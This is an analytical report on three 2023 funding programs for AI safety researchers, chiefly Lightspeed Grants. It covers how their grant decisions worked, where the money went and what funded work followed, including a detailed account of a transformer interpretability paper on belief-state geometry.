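# What came of the 2023 funding programs for individual AI safety researchers: Lightspeed Grants, Manifund regranting and OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants

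## The three funding programs and how to judge what they produced

Lightspeed Grants, Manifund's regranting program and OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants opened in 2023 to fund work on AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Lightspeed recommended $9.62M in grants, Manifund sent about $2M to projects in its first year, and OpenAI announced $10M. The money went to universities, nonprofits and independent researchers, who work on personal grants without a post at a university, company or institute. Independent researchers publish no annual reports, so donors have to piece together what came of the money from grant lists, papers, blog posts and the funders' own reviews.

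### Why new funders appeared in 2023

The Future Fund, a philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, opened in February 2022 and was the field's newest large funder that year. *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead et al., 2022) reports that by the end of June the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132M, including 76 in AI worth about $20M. Nearly half of the 262 were for less than $50,000, the sort of sum that pays one person for several months.

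The Future Fund also tried regranting on a large scale. In regranting, a donor gives several people their own budgets, and each recommends grants alone. More than 100 regrantors had budgets of between $100,000 and a few million dollars, and staff usually approved their recommendations within 72 hours. Beckstead and colleagues said they were most excited about this model, and judged that most of the grants were opportunities they would otherwise have missed. They also reported that more than half of the regrantors had not yet made any grants.

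FTX collapsed in November 2022. The Future Fund's team resigned on November 10 with an open letter, which Reynolds (2022), in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit*, reported the next day. The fund, they wrote, would apparently be unable to honor many of the grants it had committed to. Skoglund and Jona (2023), in *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety*, put the loss at several hundred million dollars a year, compared with what people had expected to come in. (EA is effective altruism, the movement around which much of this funding grew up.)

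Applications to the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes many small grants to individuals, rose from 35 a month in late 2021 to 90 a month in early 2023. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report in *April 2023: Long-Term Future Fund grant recommendations* that the fund raised its bar for funding at the end of 2022, and that the new bar would have ruled out 28% of the grants the fund had made earlier that year. By the summer of 2023, it had put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the grants that cleared the new bar.

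Funders as well as applicants complained about slowness. Oliver Habryka, who had evaluated grants for years at the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), wrote in Lightspeed's launch post that applicants could wait months for an answer, often hearing nothing in the meantime. He blamed part of the delay on "donor-chicken", in which each donor waits to see whether another will pay first. In its review of 2023, Manifund also recalled especially long waits after FTX collapsed. The only hard figure, from Bergal and colleagues, is a median response time of 29 days between January 2022 and April 2023, which is shorter than these accounts suggest. But most of that period came before the collapse, and a median doesn't show how long the slowest responses took.

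By contrast, Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of AI safety, had money but too few people to give it out. Skoglund and Jona note that in September 2023 it had one grantmaker whose main job was technical AI safety. A commenter on Wentworth's *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* (2023) argued that this kind of shortage hurts individual applicants most. Checking a $10,000 request from a stranger may take as much work as checking a $1M request from a known organization, so a busy grantmaker does better to spend the time on the organization. The commenter's figures for 2022 fit this argument, with a median AI safety grant of $239,000 at Open Philanthropy and $19,000 at the Long-Term Future Fund.

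Meanwhile, more people wanted to do the work. Wentworth, an alignment researcher, reported in July 2023 that within a month or two the field had gone from lacking good projects to lacking money, though he said this was hearsay from grantmakers. Public concern about AI had risen sharply that year, which may explain the rush of applicants. Another commenter thought the Future Fund had caused much of it by drawing people into the field with money and the promise of more. When that funding disappeared, they had to apply elsewhere. Both explanations could be true, and either would lead us to expect many applications to Lightspeed, which then received about 600.

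### How the programs worked

*Launching Lightspeed Grants (Apply by July 6th)* (Habryka, 2023) announced the first of the three programs on June 7, with an initial budget of $5M. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the online forum LessWrong, managed the program, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, was the main funder. The application form was supposed to take an hour or two.

About five evaluators judged the applications using a version of the S-Process, the method SFF uses in its own rounds. Each evaluator states how much an extra dollar to each applicant is worth at different levels of funding. An evaluator might value the first $50,000 to a researcher highly because it covers a salary, and the next $50,000 much less. Funders decide how much money each evaluator should direct, and an algorithm turns the stated values into grants. In Lightspeed's version, the algorithm first calculates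 what each evaluator would fund if nobody else were taking part. Where several evaluators have picked the same applicant, it refunds the overlap. For example, if four evaluators each give $1,000 to one organization, each gets $750 back and the organization receives $1,000. The refunds then go to each evaluator's next choices, and the cycle repeats until almost nothing is left to refund.

A single keen evaluator can be enough to get an applicant funded. Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) acknowledges this and warns that its recommendations do not represent the group's average opinion. A Lightspeed grant is therefore weak evidence that a panel thought well of the project.

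Applicants in a hurry could use a faster track, which borrowed the speculation grants of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). Individuals with their own budgets can make these grants before a round ends, and SFF counts them toward the final amount. Under the rule in *SFF's Speculation Grants Program*, if the early grant is Y and the round's final recommendation is Z, the applicant receives a further max(0, Z − Y). An applicant who already has $50,000 gets another $30,000 if the final recommendation is $80,000, but keeps the $50,000 and gets nothing more if it is $20,000. An early grant therefore raises the total only when it exceeds what the round would have given, and otherwise affects only when the money arrives.

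Manifund followed in July, about a week before *Manifund: what we're funding (week 1)* (Austin Chen, 2023) came out on July 15. Its program copied the Future Fund's regranting on a much smaller scale. An anonymous donor put up $1.5M, and 14 regrantors received budgets of $50,000 to $400,000. By Manifund's count at the end of the year, the donor had chosen five regrantors, with about $400,000 each, and Manifund had chosen eleven, with about $50,000 each, mostly from an SFF grant. A regrantor picked a project and wrote a public explanation. Manifund then checked that the grant was legal and fit its mission. It could veto any grant but expected mostly to defer to the regrantor. People could also post proposals on the site for regrantors or members of the public to fund.

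The case for this design is that one person with special knowledge of a field can spot a good researcher early and fund them without a committee. One commenter on the launch post, who had worked with the Long-Term Future Fund, preferred its practice of averaging several people's scores and warned that regrantors might not spend their money. Another objected that one of the $50,000 budgets had gone to the wife of one of the people running Manifund. Manifund replied that the couple both held budgets mainly to test the site as its users would. The risk in regranting lies in deciding who gets a budget, which replaces choosing projects as the hard decision.

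OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants*, announced in December 2023 with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, looked more like a conventional research grant program. It offered $100,000 to $2M to academic labs, nonprofits and individual researchers. Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship of $150,000, half of it a stipend and half for computing and research costs. The money was for technical research on controlling AI systems much more capable than people. One favored subject was weak-to-strong generalization, training a stronger model on a weaker model's labels as a stand-in for humans supervising superhuman AI. Others were interpretability, the study of how a neural network's internal workings produce its behavior, and scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI systems on tasks that people cannot easily check. Applicants needed no previous experience in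 the field, and OpenAI said it was actively looking for newcomers. Its announcement did not say who would pick the winners.

| | Lightspeed Grants | Manifund regranting | Superalignment Fast Grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Opened** | June 2023 | July 2023 | December 2023 |
| **Donor** | Mainly Jaan Tallinn | Anonymous donor ($1.5M), plus smaller grants | OpenAI and Eric Schmidt |
| **Announced budget** | $5M | About $2M over six months | $10M |
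| **Who decided** | About five evaluators and the funders, through an algorithm | Each regrantor alone, subject to Manifund's veto | Not stated |
| **Who could apply** | Individuals, nonprofits, projects without a charitable sponsor | Individuals, charities, some companies | Academic labs, nonprofits, individuals; graduate students for fellowships |
| **Grant size** | $5K–$5M | Best suited to $1K–$200K | $100K–$2M; fellowships $150K |
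| **Promised response** | 14 days on the fast track, otherwise 30–60 days | Under two weeks expected, after a first conversation | Within four weeks of the closing date |

The response times in the last row are hard to compare because each program counted from a different point. Lightspeed's 14 days ran from submission. Habryka was confident about the slower deadline, around the start of August, but less so about the fast track, where he thought a quick answer might often be a rejection. Manifund's two weeks began only after a regrantor and a recipient had talked, so the estimate leaves out the time it took to get a regrantor's attention. OpenAI counted from its closing date, which its application page gives as February 18, 2024. A student who applied in December could therefore wait about three months, until the middle of March, without OpenAI breaking its promise. The programs also mostly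 promised a date for an answer, not for payment.

None of the three programs was reserved for individuals. Lightspeed came closest to being designed for them. It accepted people without an institution, arranged for another charity to handle the money where necessary, and would pay a salary. By contrast, Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2023-H2 Grant Round Application Announcement* (2023) describes the fund's ordinary grants as being for existing charities. But Lightspeed also took requests from established nonprofits on the same form. OpenAI's minimum grant of $100,000 suited a university lab better than a person asking for six months' pay.

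Finding the share that reached individuals therefore requires going through the lists of grants, and an individual grantee is not always an independent researcher. Lightspeed was willing to fund PhD students, and OpenAI's fellowships were only for graduate students. These students have a university, a supervisor and usually another source of income, and they might well have done similar research without the grant.

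### Judging what a grant produced

It is sensible to start with a complete list of recipients. Starting from well-known papers and tracing them back to grants is quicker, but it finds only successes. Funders understandably tend to focus on those. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026*, an appeal to donors, presents a handful of its best early grants and argues that a few successes can prove the program was worthwhile, because a few grants produce most of the value in this kind of giving. If one grant in fifty produced more value than the whole program cost, the program was indeed worthwhile even if the other forty-nine produced nothing. But a donor deciding whether to fund the next program also needs to know how often such successes occur, which requires a list that includes the other forty-nine.

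The next step is to trace each recipient's work and decide what to credit to the grant. An acknowledged output is work that lists the grant as a source of support. An inferred output is work by a grantee on the funded subject, soon after the grant, that does not mention it. Suppose a researcher receives $40,000 in September 2023 for six months of interpretability research. In April 2024 she publishes an interpretability paper in which she thanks the program, so it is an acknowledged output. In June she posts a second study on the same subject with no funding note, so it is an inferred output. A paper on AI policy that she posted in October 2023 is neither, because it is not on the funded subject and she had probably written most of it before the money arrived.

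Acknowledged outputs deserve more weight than inferred ones. An acknowledgment establishes that the grant supported the work, though a paper may list four funders and rarely shows what each one paid for. For an inferred output, even the support is a guess, which becomes less reliable as more time passes after the grant or if the grantee has since taken a job. Later jobs and grants are not outputs. They show that someone else thought well of the grantee, which is useful to know, but they can come about for many reasons.

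Neither kind of output establishes a grant's counterfactual effect, which is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the grant. In the example, if another fund would have paid the researcher the same sum a month later, the grant only brought the two studies forward by a month. That may still be worth something, but it is much less than producing two studies that would not otherwise exist.

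Timaeus, a research group that studies how neural networks change during training, received its first funding in August 2023, when Manifund regrantors gave it $143,000. It later merged with another organization, Resolution, and won a $160M grant from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Manifund calculates that if its own grant had been a stake in a startup, the stake would have grown 53-fold, to $7.6M, more than all the regranting money Manifund had given out up to then. But the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) also lists Timaeus among its grantees for the second half of 2023, with $426,000 from SFF's own round and $29,400 from Lightspeed. Manifund's calculation measures how much the organization grew after the grant, but doesn't show whether Timaeus would have started anyway, a few months later, on SFF's money.

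Better evidence would be a decision that clearly depended on the grant. Beckstead and colleagues describe one such case at the Future Fund. A regrantor offered a law student, Braden Leach, money to work on biosecurity policy while he had an offer from a law firm pending. The fund approved the grant within 24 hours and he took it. Because he had a specific alternative with a deadline, this is about as good as this sort of evidence gets, though the account comes from the funder. Most grants leave nothing so clear, so an outsider has to ask who else was likely to fund the work, and in this field there were usually candidates. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* estimates that funders spent about $111M on AI safety in 2024, including $63.6M from Open Philanthropy, $9.9M from Superalignment Fast Grants and $1.5M from Manifund.

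The three programs also overlapped. Tallinn was the main funder of Lightspeed and the largest funder of SFF, whose grant paid for most of Manifund's smaller budgets. Neuronpedia, an interpretability website, received its first $2,500 through Manifund and later won money from Superalignment Fast Grants. Adding the programs' results together would count projects like Neuronpedia twice.

The gaps in the record only become visible after someone has gone through the list name by name. SFF's table identifies many Lightspeed grants by only a surname and two or three words, with the purpose still to be announced. A searcher who finds nothing under a common surname may have looked for the wrong person. Some grants, such as those for study, translation or a workshop, would never have led to a paper. A grantee who spent six months learning the field and then joined a company's safety team did roughly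 what the funder hoped for, without producing anything a search would find.

Other work is missing from the public record because someone wanted it kept private. Bergal and colleagues say that 52 of the Long-Term Future Fund's 327 grantees between January 2022 and April 2023 asked for no public report on their grants. Manifund's record is fuller partly because it publishes everything and sends people with sensitive projects to other funders. Even so, its record of a project often ends with the payment. Manifund admitted at the end of 2023 that, as far as it could tell, grantees and grantmakers had little contact once a grant was made. A missing final report doesn't suggest that a project failed if nobody asked for one.

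If a search finds no output from a grant, that is some evidence that the grant produced none. The evidence is stronger when the grantee promised a paper, has an unusual name and has had three years to publish. It is very weak when the only description of the grant is a surname and the word "research". The tally should list recipients whose searches found nothing as "no output found", and use "failed" only when the grantee or the funder has said the project failed.

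## Who received money from Lightspeed Grants

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) listed Lightspeed's recipients in the results of its own separate round, which ran at the same time, because Tallinn, who funded both, asked it to. Lightspeed did not publish its own list. The table in Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) has 95 rows with a Lightspeed amount, totaling $9,623,415. SFF's own round recommended slightly less, $9.16M.

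Lightspeed settled its amounts first. SFF's evaluators, a different group, then worked toward a total for each applicant that included Lightspeed's share. For example, Lightspeed recommended $22,125 for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and SFF recommended $397,875, for a total of exactly $420,000. A small SFF recommendation alongside one from Lightspeed therefore doesn't necessarily mean that SFF thought little of the applicant.

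### Reading the table

Lightspeed decided its grants in two tranches. Each entry gives the total grant, followed by the first-tranche amount in parentheses. The entry for Hebbar Cognition Theory, "$269,200 ($203,200)", means $203,200 in the first tranche and $66,000 in the second. The entry for Bloom's Trajectory Models Study, "$52,000 ($0)", means that the whole grant came in the second tranche.

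In the SFF columns, parentheses instead hold SFF's early speculation grants. Four recipients had speculation grants large enough to replace their second tranche from Lightspeed. One was Orthogonal, a small AI alignment group, for which Lightspeed recommended $493,000, with $438,000 in the first tranche and $55,000 in the second. Orthogonal's speculation grant of $275,000 was larger than the second tranche, so it replaced it. Orthogonal was therefore due $438,000 plus $275,000, or $713,000, a total that its row doesn't show.

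| Recipient | Lightspeed total | First tranche | Second tranche | Speculation grant | Amount due |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hebbar Cognition Theory** | $269,200 | $203,200 | $66,000 | None | $269,200 |
| **Bloom's Trajectory Models Study** | $52,000 | $0 | $52,000 | None | $52,000 |
| **Orthogonal** | $493,000 | $438,000 | $55,000 | $275,000 | $713,000 |
| **Wytham Abbey** | $76,000 | $0 | $76,000 | $275,000 | $275,000 |

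Wytham Abbey (a conference venue near Oxford), the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and SERI MATS (a program that pairs new alignment researchers with mentors) got nothing extra from Lightspeed's recommendations. Across the four rows, $450,943 of Lightspeed's money went toward speculation grants. Lightspeed's recommendations therefore added about $9.17M to what grantees were due, rather than the headline $9.62M.

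Oliver Habryka, who ran the round, attributed the second tranche to a larger budget. He recalled in the forum thread *I’m interested to know why we haven’t seen Lightspeed Grants again?* that more money arrived after the first decisions and led Lightspeed to reverse some rejections. The table is consistent with his account. The first tranche came to $5.67M across 68 rows, not far above the $5M Lightspeed had announced. The second came to $3.95M, with about half for 27 rows that had no first-tranche funding and the rest for increases to 51 of the earlier grants.

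### Where the money went

Sorting the 95 rows by their labels gives the following picture.

| | Rows | Total | Share of all money | Median grant | Share of first tranche | Share of second tranche |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AI research by individuals** | 27 | $2.65M | 27% | $75,500 | 27% | 29% |
| **AI research organizations** | 11 | $2.50M | 26% | $231,500 | 33% | 15% |
| **Training and field-building** | 27 | $2.18M | 23% | $51,700 | 13% | 36% |
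| **Advocacy and policy** | 14 | $1.56M | 16% | $47,650 | 21% | 9% |
| **Not about AI, or no sign of AI in the label** | 16 | $0.74M | 8% | $36,965 | 6% | 10% |
| **All** | 95 | $9.62M | 100% | $54,900 | 100% | 100% |

Research by individuals received the most money, but only about a quarter of the total. That share is partly a guess because the labels are so short. A surname followed by an AI research subject counts here as an individual's research, even where the sum could pay several people. So do two research projects with neither a surname nor a recognizable organization, LLM Safety Research and Shard Theory Model Internals. Hebbar Cognition Theory, Dupuis Cyborg Cognition and Fox Agency Research also count because cognition and agency are common subjects in alignment theory. Greene Lab Cognitive Oversight counts as an organization because its label mentions a lab.

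Grants that are hard to classify could move the share for individuals by several points. Campos Safer AI Project ($325,800) may well be an organization under its founder's name, and Haddad Automating Experts ($186,700) could be a team or a company. Without those two, the share falls to 22%. It rises to 30% after keeping them and adding Greene Lab and the four vaguest labels that might refer to an individual's AI research (Freestyle Research, Vinelight, Acs Base Rate Forecast and Monson Energy Surface Extraction). In every case, most of Lightspeed's money went to something other than individuals doing AI research.

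Fifty of the 95 rows begin with what looks like a surname, which suggests that the money went to a named person. These grants add up to $3.87M, or 40% of the total. But many of them were not for individual research. Gleave Alignment Summit ($187,500) was an event, and Schnabel AI Safety Litigation ($404,200) presumably paid for lawyers.

Six of the 27 entries for individual research were for more than $180,000 each and made up 56% of the money. The other 21 averaged about $55,000. These sums are larger than the recipients' pay, because individuals who would live on the grant were told on the application form to include payroll costs and self-employment tax.

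Interpretability is the most common named subject, with seven grants worth $412,600. Another seven, worth $850,200, are labelled only with a surname and "AI safety research" or "alignment research". The largest are Payor Alignment Research, at $266,000, and Wang AI Safety Research, at $244,500. Some of the largest grants therefore have the least informative labels, which makes it harder to trace what those researchers went on to produce.

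Together, the 11 research organizations received almost as much as the 27 individual projects. Besides Orthogonal, the largest recipients were FAR AI, a research nonprofit, with $472,577, and Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, with $401,627. Several already had other funding. SFF's own round recommended $404,000 for FAR AI and $164,000 for Palisade on top of Lightspeed's amounts.

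The share for training and field-building changed most between the tranches, rising from 13% of the first to 36% of the second. Much of the increase went to a few established recipients. Three teams at the Centre for Effective Altruism, which handle events, websites and community health, received nothing in the first tranche and $405,000 in the second. The second tranche also included $297,818 for SERI MATS, which the speculation grant covered. The share for individual research barely changed. The first tranche, when money was tighter, suggests that Lightspeed's evaluators ranked research organizations well ahead of field-building, even though field-building received nearly as much overall.

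The Long-Term Future Fund, also in this class, received $197,659. It makes grants to individuals, so some of the money probably reached independent researchers indirectly. Smaller grants went to a hackathon, translations, a course in Oxford and a local group in Aachen.

The litigation project received the most money in advocacy and policy, followed by the Legal Priorities Project ($302,900), the Campaign for Responsible AI ($250,000) and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience ($226,500), a British think tank. This category also includes Global Shield, which works on policy for all kinds of global catastrophe. Campaigns to pause or ban the development of advanced AI received $138,900, about 1.4% of the total, split among Elmore AI Moratorium Movement, Colbourn AGI Moratorium and PauseAI.

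Borderlon, in *AI doomsayers funded by billionaires ramp up lobbying*, named Lightspeed among the funders of the Center for AI Policy and the Center for AI Safety, which each spent close to $100,000 on lobbying in the last quarter of 2023. Lightspeed recommended only $16,154 for the Center for AI Safety, apart from the $22,125 for its Action Fund that a speculation grant had already covered. The table has no row for the Center for AI Policy, which may have received its grant under another name, though this can't be checked from the table.

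Lightspeed was open to projects outside AI from the start. *Launching Lightspeed Grants (Apply by July 6th)* invited applications outside the program's main areas and predicted that several would succeed. Eight of the 16 rows in the last class, totaling $375,830, are clearly for projects outside AI, such as vegan nutrition, the replication crisis in science, and SecureDNA's work on screening orders for synthetic DNA. The other eight, totaling $364,600, have labels too vague to classify, such as "Marks Runway Crowdfunding".

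### Large grants and small ones

The median grant was $54,900, but a few large grants raised the mean to about $101,000. The 15 largest account for just over half of the money. Orthogonal has the largest recommendation, followed by FAR AI, the litigation project, Palisade and, at $339,900, the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience. FAR AI would be first without the $55,000 that Orthogonal's speculation grant absorbed.

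Five recommendations are below $5,000, the smallest request that Lightspeed had invited. Two of them, for Chaudhry AI-Bio Policy and Hiremath Interpretability Tools, are for exactly $1,000, which is too little to have paid for a research project. Eight other recommendations increased by exactly $1,000 in the second tranche. It is unlikely that ten projects each needed that sum, so the amounts probably result from how the algorithm divided the money.

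Lightspeed also funded recipients its organizers already thought well of. The launch post listed seven earlier grants by other funds as examples of what Habryka hoped to support. Four of those recipients also seem to be in the Lightspeed table: SERI MATS, FAR AI, Daniel Filan's podcast on AI risk, and Robert Miles, who makes videos on AI safety. These four rows total about $870,000 and provide little evidence that an open call for applications finds people whom existing funders would miss.

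### How many applicants succeeded

Lightspeed received about 600 requests. Each applicant gave a default amount and a maximum. The defaults totaled about $150M and the maximums about $350M. More than 200 applicants asked to be considered for an early grant as well as in the main round.

The 95 rows amount to about 16% of the roughly 600 requests. The 68 rows of the first tranche, before the extra money came in, were about 11%. One rejected applicant concluded that Lightspeed could fund only about 3% of applications, but that figure is the share of requested dollars that the original budget could cover ($5M of the $150M in default requests).

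Two things explain the gap between 3% and 16%. The budget almost doubled, so that Lightspeed eventually recommended 6.4% of the default dollars. Grants were also much smaller than requests. The average default request was $250,000 and the average recommendation was about $101,000, or 41% as much. The relation between the two rates is

share of dollars = share of requests × (average grant ÷ average request),

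which here gives 0.16 × 0.41, or about 6.4%. The totals don't reveal whether Lightspeed favored people who asked for little or gave most of its grantees less than they wanted. An applicant would want to know, because a grant covering 40% of a salary may be of no use to someone who has to quit a job to take it.

The 16% is approximate. Some applicants have several rows, including three under the name Van Nostrand, but the number of requests also includes some repeat applicants, because the launch post encouraged people with more than one project to submit separate applications. The rate falls to about 15% if the three rows in which a speculation grant covered the whole Lightspeed recommendation are left out.

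For comparison, Bergal and colleagues report that the Long-Term Future Fund accepted 37.4% of applications between January 2022 and April 2023, or 50% excluding those it rejected at first glance. Lightspeed was less than half as likely to accept an application. The gap may largely reflect differences in timing and applicants rather than stricter evaluators. Much of the Long-Term Future Fund's period came before it raised its bar for funding, and Lightspeed had advertised for projects across a wide range of subjects, which may have brought in more applications with little chance of being funded.

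### The good grants left unfunded

Habryka estimated during the round that $15M to $20M of the requests met the bar he had used at SFF and the Long-Term Future Fund. He thought he could have found another $5M to $10M of the same quality with more time. Lightspeed's final $9.62M was 48% to 64% of his first estimate. If he would have approved every grant Lightspeed made, that estimate implies that $5.4M to $10.4M of requests that met his bar went without Lightspeed money. The gap is larger if some grants fell below his bar, which is likely because five evaluators each had a say.

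This is the best available estimate of how much more Lightspeed could have spent well, but it is one person's judgment. Habryka was looking for more donors at the time, which gave him an incentive to believe that good projects were going unfunded. But he was an experienced grantmaker, and he wasn't claiming that everyone deserved money, since even $20M is only 13% of the default requests. Some applicants whom Lightspeed rejected will also have found the money elsewhere, so those he liked did not necessarily all go without.

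Funding the rest would have required money for evaluating applications as well as for the grants themselves. In the later forum thread, Habryka said that five evaluators had received honorariums of $20,000, and that the round had taken around eight months of staff time at Lightcone. If each evaluator received $20,000, the honorariums alone came to about $170 per request. He thought Lightcone would need about $500,000 a year to keep running such rounds, or about 5% of what this one gave out. Lightcone had trouble finding a donor to cover even this modest overhead. Open Philanthropy declined to fund any of Lightcone's work except LessWrong, and Habryka named the lack of operating money as one of the main reasons Lightspeed had not held a second round.

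## What researchers funded by Lightspeed Grants went on to produce

One of four Lightspeed grants to individuals led to an influential paper and a new research organization. Its recipient, Adam Shai, is the only one of the four to name Lightspeed as a source of support. The other three grants probably went to Vivek Hebbar, James Payor and Jacques Thibodeau, whose surnames and subjects fit the labels in the table of grants. Hebbar now works at an established research group, and Payor and Thibodeau describe projects of their own. Nothing in the three researchers' public work clearly links it to a Lightspeed grant.

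Hebbar's and Payor's grants are the two largest that seem to be for one researcher's work. Shai's is the median grant for individual AI research, and Thibodeau's is slightly larger. The four grants total $698,700, about 26% of what Lightspeed recommended for individual AI research. They can't show how often such grants succeed, because they are not a random sample. Shai's paper is well known, and all four surnames are easier to trace than the one in "Wang AI Safety Research".

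The count leaves out the other 23 individual grants, including Shard Theory Model Internals ($116,500), Jha Agent Foundations Research ($100,400) and the interpretability grants labelled Nabeshima, Farnik and Jose. Those researchers may still have produced work.

| Grant | Amount | Likely recipient | Output tied to the grant | Current or latest known work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hebbar Cognition Theory** | $269,200 | Vivek Hebbar (inferred) | None established | Staff member at Redwood Research |
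| **Payor Alignment Research** | $266,000 | James Payor (inferred) | None established | Developing a programming language for verified software |
| **Thibodeau Alignment Research** | $88,000 | Jacques Thibodeau (inferred) | None established | Independent researcher |
| **Shai Interpretability Research** | $75,500 | Adam Shai (confirmed) | Acknowledged: a forum post that became a conference paper | Co-leads Simplex at the Astera Institute |

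### Adam Shai and the geometry of beliefs

Shai came to AI safety from neuroscience. He has a PhD from Caltech and spent over a decade studying the neural basis of intelligent behavior, most recently at Stanford, according to the mentoring program MATS (SERI MATS in the grant table). In April 2024, about nine months after Lightspeed's application deadline, he published a forum post, *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. He wrote that the work began on a Lightspeed grant and continued at PIBBSS, a program that helps academics from other fields move into AI safety. In May, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) expanded the post into a paper with the same title, which later appeared at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

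The paper is about what a language model has to keep track of to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). Its theory comes from computational mechanics, a branch of mathematics about what the best possible prediction requires. To predict a sequence, even someone who knows exactly how it is produced has to work out which stage the process has reached.

One of the paper's examples is a machine that prints a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, and repeats. An observer knows the pattern but not the machine's place in it. The machine has three hidden states, depending on whether it is about to print the 0, the 1 or the random digit. The observer starts by giving each state a probability of 1/3.

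If the machine prints a 1, it was either the fixed 1 or a random digit that happened to be 1. The fixed 1 is twice as likely, because the random digit is a 1 only half the time. The observer now gives a probability of 2/3 to the random digit coming next and 1/3 to the fixed 0. If the machine then prints another 1, the first must have been the fixed 1 and the second the random digit, so a 0 comes next.

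Shai and his coauthors write the observer's belief as a row of probabilities, η, with one entry for each hidden state. For each token x, a matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ gives the probability of printing x while moving from one state to another. After the observer sees x, the new belief is

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**),

where **1** is a column of ones. The denominator adds up the entries of the numerator, so dividing by it makes the new probabilities sum to 1. In the example, the first 1 turns (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) into (1/6, 0, 1/3). Dividing by the total, 1/2, gives (1/3, 0, 2/3).

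Different beliefs can produce the same prediction for the next token. After seeing 0 and then 1, the observer knows that the random digit comes next. After seeing 1 and then 0, the observer thinks the fixed 0 and the fixed 1 are equally likely to come next. In both cases, the next digit has an equal chance of being 0 or 1. But the digit after it is certain to be 0 in the first case and has a 3/4 chance of being 1 in the second. An observer who forgot the difference would predict the next digit equally well but the one after it less accurately.

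This suggests that a network trained only to predict the next token should still preserve the whole belief. The argument is clearest for recurrent networks, which carry a single running state forward. It is less clear for transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, because they have direct access to all the earlier tokens. The researchers therefore treated the claim as a hypothesis and tested it.

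They trained a small transformer on strings from Mess3, a process with three hidden states and three tokens. A belief about the current hidden state consists of three probabilities that sum to 1, so it can be drawn as a point in a triangle, with certainty about one state at each corner. For Mess3, the points for all possible beliefs form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. Predicting that this fractal would appear inside the transformer was demanding, since the training data was just strings of the letters A, B and C.

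The network had four layers, each of which read from and added to the residual stream, a list of 64 numbers for each token. The researchers calculated the correct belief for every input, then used linear regression to look for it in those 64 numbers. They found a two-dimensional slice in which the network's activity formed the predicted fractal.

A regression using 64 numbers might produce the right shape by accident, so the team ran several checks. The fractal emerged gradually during training, so it was not just a product of the network's design. A regression fitted to 20% of the data also recovered the pattern in the other 80%. When the team shuffled which belief went with which input, the regression placed every point at the center of the triangle.

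A second experiment tested whether the network preserved more than its next prediction. The process produces two random digits and then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. It has 36 distinct belief states, many of which lead to the same next-token prediction. The distances between beliefs in the network closely matched the distances between the correct beliefs, with an R² of 0.95 (1 is a perfect fit), but matched the distances between next-token predictions much less well, with an R² of 0.31.

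In this second network, the full pattern appeared only when the researchers combined the activity of all the layers. The last layer only has to produce the next prediction, so it can drop distinctions that don't affect that prediction. Anyone who checked only the last layer would have wrongly concluded that the beliefs were missing.

The theory doesn't require networks to represent beliefs linearly. The paper cites a transformer that Rick Goldstein built by hand, which solves the second task perfectly without doing so. The linear pattern is therefore an empirical finding about trained networks, and other networks might not share it.

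The test processes had only three to five hidden states and two or three tokens, while modern language models have vocabularies of more than 50,000 tokens. For natural language, a full belief would need more dimensions than the residual stream has, so a model could store it only in compressed form. The experiments also didn't show that the network calculates the beliefs by a procedure like the formula above, only that the beliefs were present.

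### Who can take credit for the paper

Lightspeed shares the credit with at least two other programs. MATS lists the paper by Shai and colleagues as the work of its fellow Paul Riechers, a coauthor. *Why I funded PIBBSS* (2024), a donor's account of a grant to that program, names Shai's approach among the highlights of PIBBSS's record. Shai's post mentions all three programs, but the paper's title page gives his affiliations as PIBBSS and Simplex, the organization he later founded, so a search that started from those affiliations would miss Lightspeed.

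Jaan Tallinn, Lightspeed's main funder, also funded the other two programs, PIBBSS and MATS. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $186,000 of his money for PIBBSS and listed an early grant of $885,000 to MATS in the column for his money. It is therefore easier to say that his giving as a whole helped produce the paper than to say how much Lightspeed's $75,500 contributed.

### What followed from Shai's research

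Shai and Riechers announced in the April 2024 post that they had received funding to start Simplex, and they later sought more funding on Manifund. By July 2025, Simplex was expanding its team with money from the Astera Institute, which now lists Shai as Simplex's co-lead. The two founders have mentored researchers at MATS and PIBBSS, the programs that supported their early work.

Other donors were funding Simplex by the time of its later papers, so these are not strictly outputs of the Lightspeed grant, but they show whether the first result led anywhere. One, accepted by the ICML machine learning conference in 2025, addresses a puzzle left by the original paper. The belief formula works one token at a time, with each new belief depending on the last, whereas attention, the part of a transformer that gathers information from earlier tokens, handles them in parallel.

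Simplex worked out what the formula becomes if a network can only add up separate contributions from earlier positions. This version gives a different geometric pattern from the full formula, and the researchers predicted that the pattern would appear after the first attention layer, before the next component had processed the information. The measured patterns matched well, though not perfectly. This partly explains how the network builds up its beliefs, which the first paper had left open.

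Another project studied in-context learning, a model's ability to get better at a task from the text in its prompt, without further training. In one example, a network trains on sequences of flips from 29 coins with different biases, including one fair coin. It then sees flips from the fair coin without being told which coin it is. If the first flip is heads, the best guess shifts toward coins that favor heads, so predictions get worse before they get better. The theory predicts that this early setback will be larger when the training data includes more coins, and the results of Simplex's experiments matched this prediction. A model's behavior on one task therefore depends partly on the other tasks in its training data.

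It is less clear how much this work will help with AI safety. A reader of Simplex's 2025 progress report asked whether such basic research might advance AI capabilities more than safety. Simplex hopes that a theory of what models represent will make interpretability more reliable. That would require the methods to work on full-sized language models, where progress has been slower.

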